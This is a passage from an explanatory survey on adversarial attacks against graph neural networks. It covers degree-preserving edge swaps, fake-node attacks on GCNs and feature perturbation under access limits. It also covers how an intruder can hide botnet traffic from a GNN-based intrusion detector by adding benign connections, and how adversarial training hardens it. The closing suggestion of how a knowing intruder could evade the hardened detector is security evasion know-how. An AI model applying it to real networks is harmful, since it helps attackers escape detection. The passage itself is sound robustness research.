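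Over-robustness is still a useful concept, because a network that ignores many false links may also ignore many genuine ones. It also matters when interpreting benchmark results. For nodes with few links, the results for a single false link are more informative than those for several. Adding five false links to a paper that had one genuine link can leave a classifier with little evidence for the right topic, so a wrong prediction there reveals less about the network's weaknesses than an error after one false link.

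Checking the distribution of link counts doesn't solve the problem. *AHSG* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which the attacker replaces the links i–j and u–v with i–v and u–j. Each of the four nodes loses one neighbour and gains another, so its number of links stays the same. Repeating such swaps can rewire the whole graph without changing the distribution.

Their attack tries to preserve each node's class more directly. It mixes a trained GCN's hidden representations of nodes in the same class, choosing the mixture that causes the most errors in the GCN's next layer. It then uses PGD to find edge changes that reproduce the mixed representations. The idea is that nodes in a class share its defining features, so a mixture should keep them. But this relies on the GCN's hidden layer to represent what the class means, and the attack is possible because GCNs sometimes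 represent that incorrectly.

### What attackers can change in practice

Even a small budget is unrealistic if the attacker cannot make the changes. *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* raised this objection in 2018. Changing the links between existing users would require access to their accounts or the company's servers, but anyone can register new accounts and link them to existing ones.

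In *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018), the attacker starts with new nodes that have no features or links. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly adds the feature and the link with the strongest gradients. A second version trains another network to tell fake nodes from real ones and chooses features that fool it.

To attack a single node on Cora or Citeseer, the attacker added three fake nodes with about five links each. In 90% of attempts, the GCN then predicted the class the attacker had chosen. For a group of 100 nodes, the success rate was 78%. When the attacker accepted any wrong class, the GCN's accuracy on the group fell to as little as 3%.

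The group attack was large relative to its number of targets. The fake nodes amounted to 2.5% of the graph and had ten links each, which on Cora means about 68 nodes and 680 links, or nearly seven links for every target. The attack also requires a network where accounts can create links without the other side's consent, which is usually true of following someone but not of friend requests.

Attackers with a few existing accounts face other limits. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) also tested their method for choosing influential nodes under a stricter limit, which excluded the 30% of nodes with the most links. Changing the features of 1% of nodes still lowered a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 75.1% to 67.8%. The accuracy of a network that combines the outputs of all its layers fell from 72.9% to 49.0%. These attacks did not change any links,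 but they show that limited access can be enough to reduce accuracy.

Accidental damage is much less serious for many networks. When Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, randomly deleted half the links in four graphs, a graph attention network lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on average. They didn't test adaptive attacks, and stability under random deletion isn't evidence of resistance to them.

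#### Hiding from an intrusion detector

An attacker's options are clearer in computer networks. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Galli, Venturi and colleagues studied E-GraphSAGE, a detector that represents addresses in a company's network as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Each edge has features such as duration and number of bytes, and the detector classifies it as benign or malicious. E-GraphSAGE isn't a GCN, but it also combines information from each node's neighbourhood.

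The intruder has taken over a computer inside the network and wants to hide its malicious traffic. They can't see the training data or the detector's output, and they can't edit the graph. But they can start new connections, and the monitoring system will add those to the graph. Galli and colleagues tested three options:

- Harmless connections from the compromised computer to random others were the most damaging in nearly all cases.
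- Malicious connections to random computers often became easier to detect once there were many of them, because they formed a conspicuous pattern.
- Adding new nodes had little effect unless the attacker added more than 100.

On traffic from the Menti botnet, the detector found every malicious connection in the clean graph. When the intruder added harmless connections, the average detection rate fell to 2.7%. This average is too low to include the clean graph's 100% rate, so it must cover only the tests with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 added connections. Even one added connection must therefore have reduced detection to 13.5% or less. The intruder only needed to add ordinary traffic in the right place, without a surrogate model or gradients.

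The defence is a simple form of adversarial training. The detector trains for 100 rounds on clean data, then for another 100 rounds with additional benign connections. These are copies of real benign connections, with the same traffic features, moved to addresses with very few links. The number of copies increases every 20 rounds. This teaches the detector that unusual links can be harmless, and it doesn't require a search for the worst possible graph.

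The hardened detector's average detection rate for Menti under the same attack was 92.6%. On clean data, the average F1 score across the five botnets in that dataset rose slightly, from 0.959 to 0.962. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

Menti was the best case, but gains were also substantial for some other threats, such as the Rbot and Murlo botnets. No hardened detector was perfect under attack. Galli and colleagues didn't test an intruder who knew how the detector had been trained. Since the copied connections join only addresses that are rarely used, such an intruder could try contacting the busiest servers instead, which would also look more like normal traffic.
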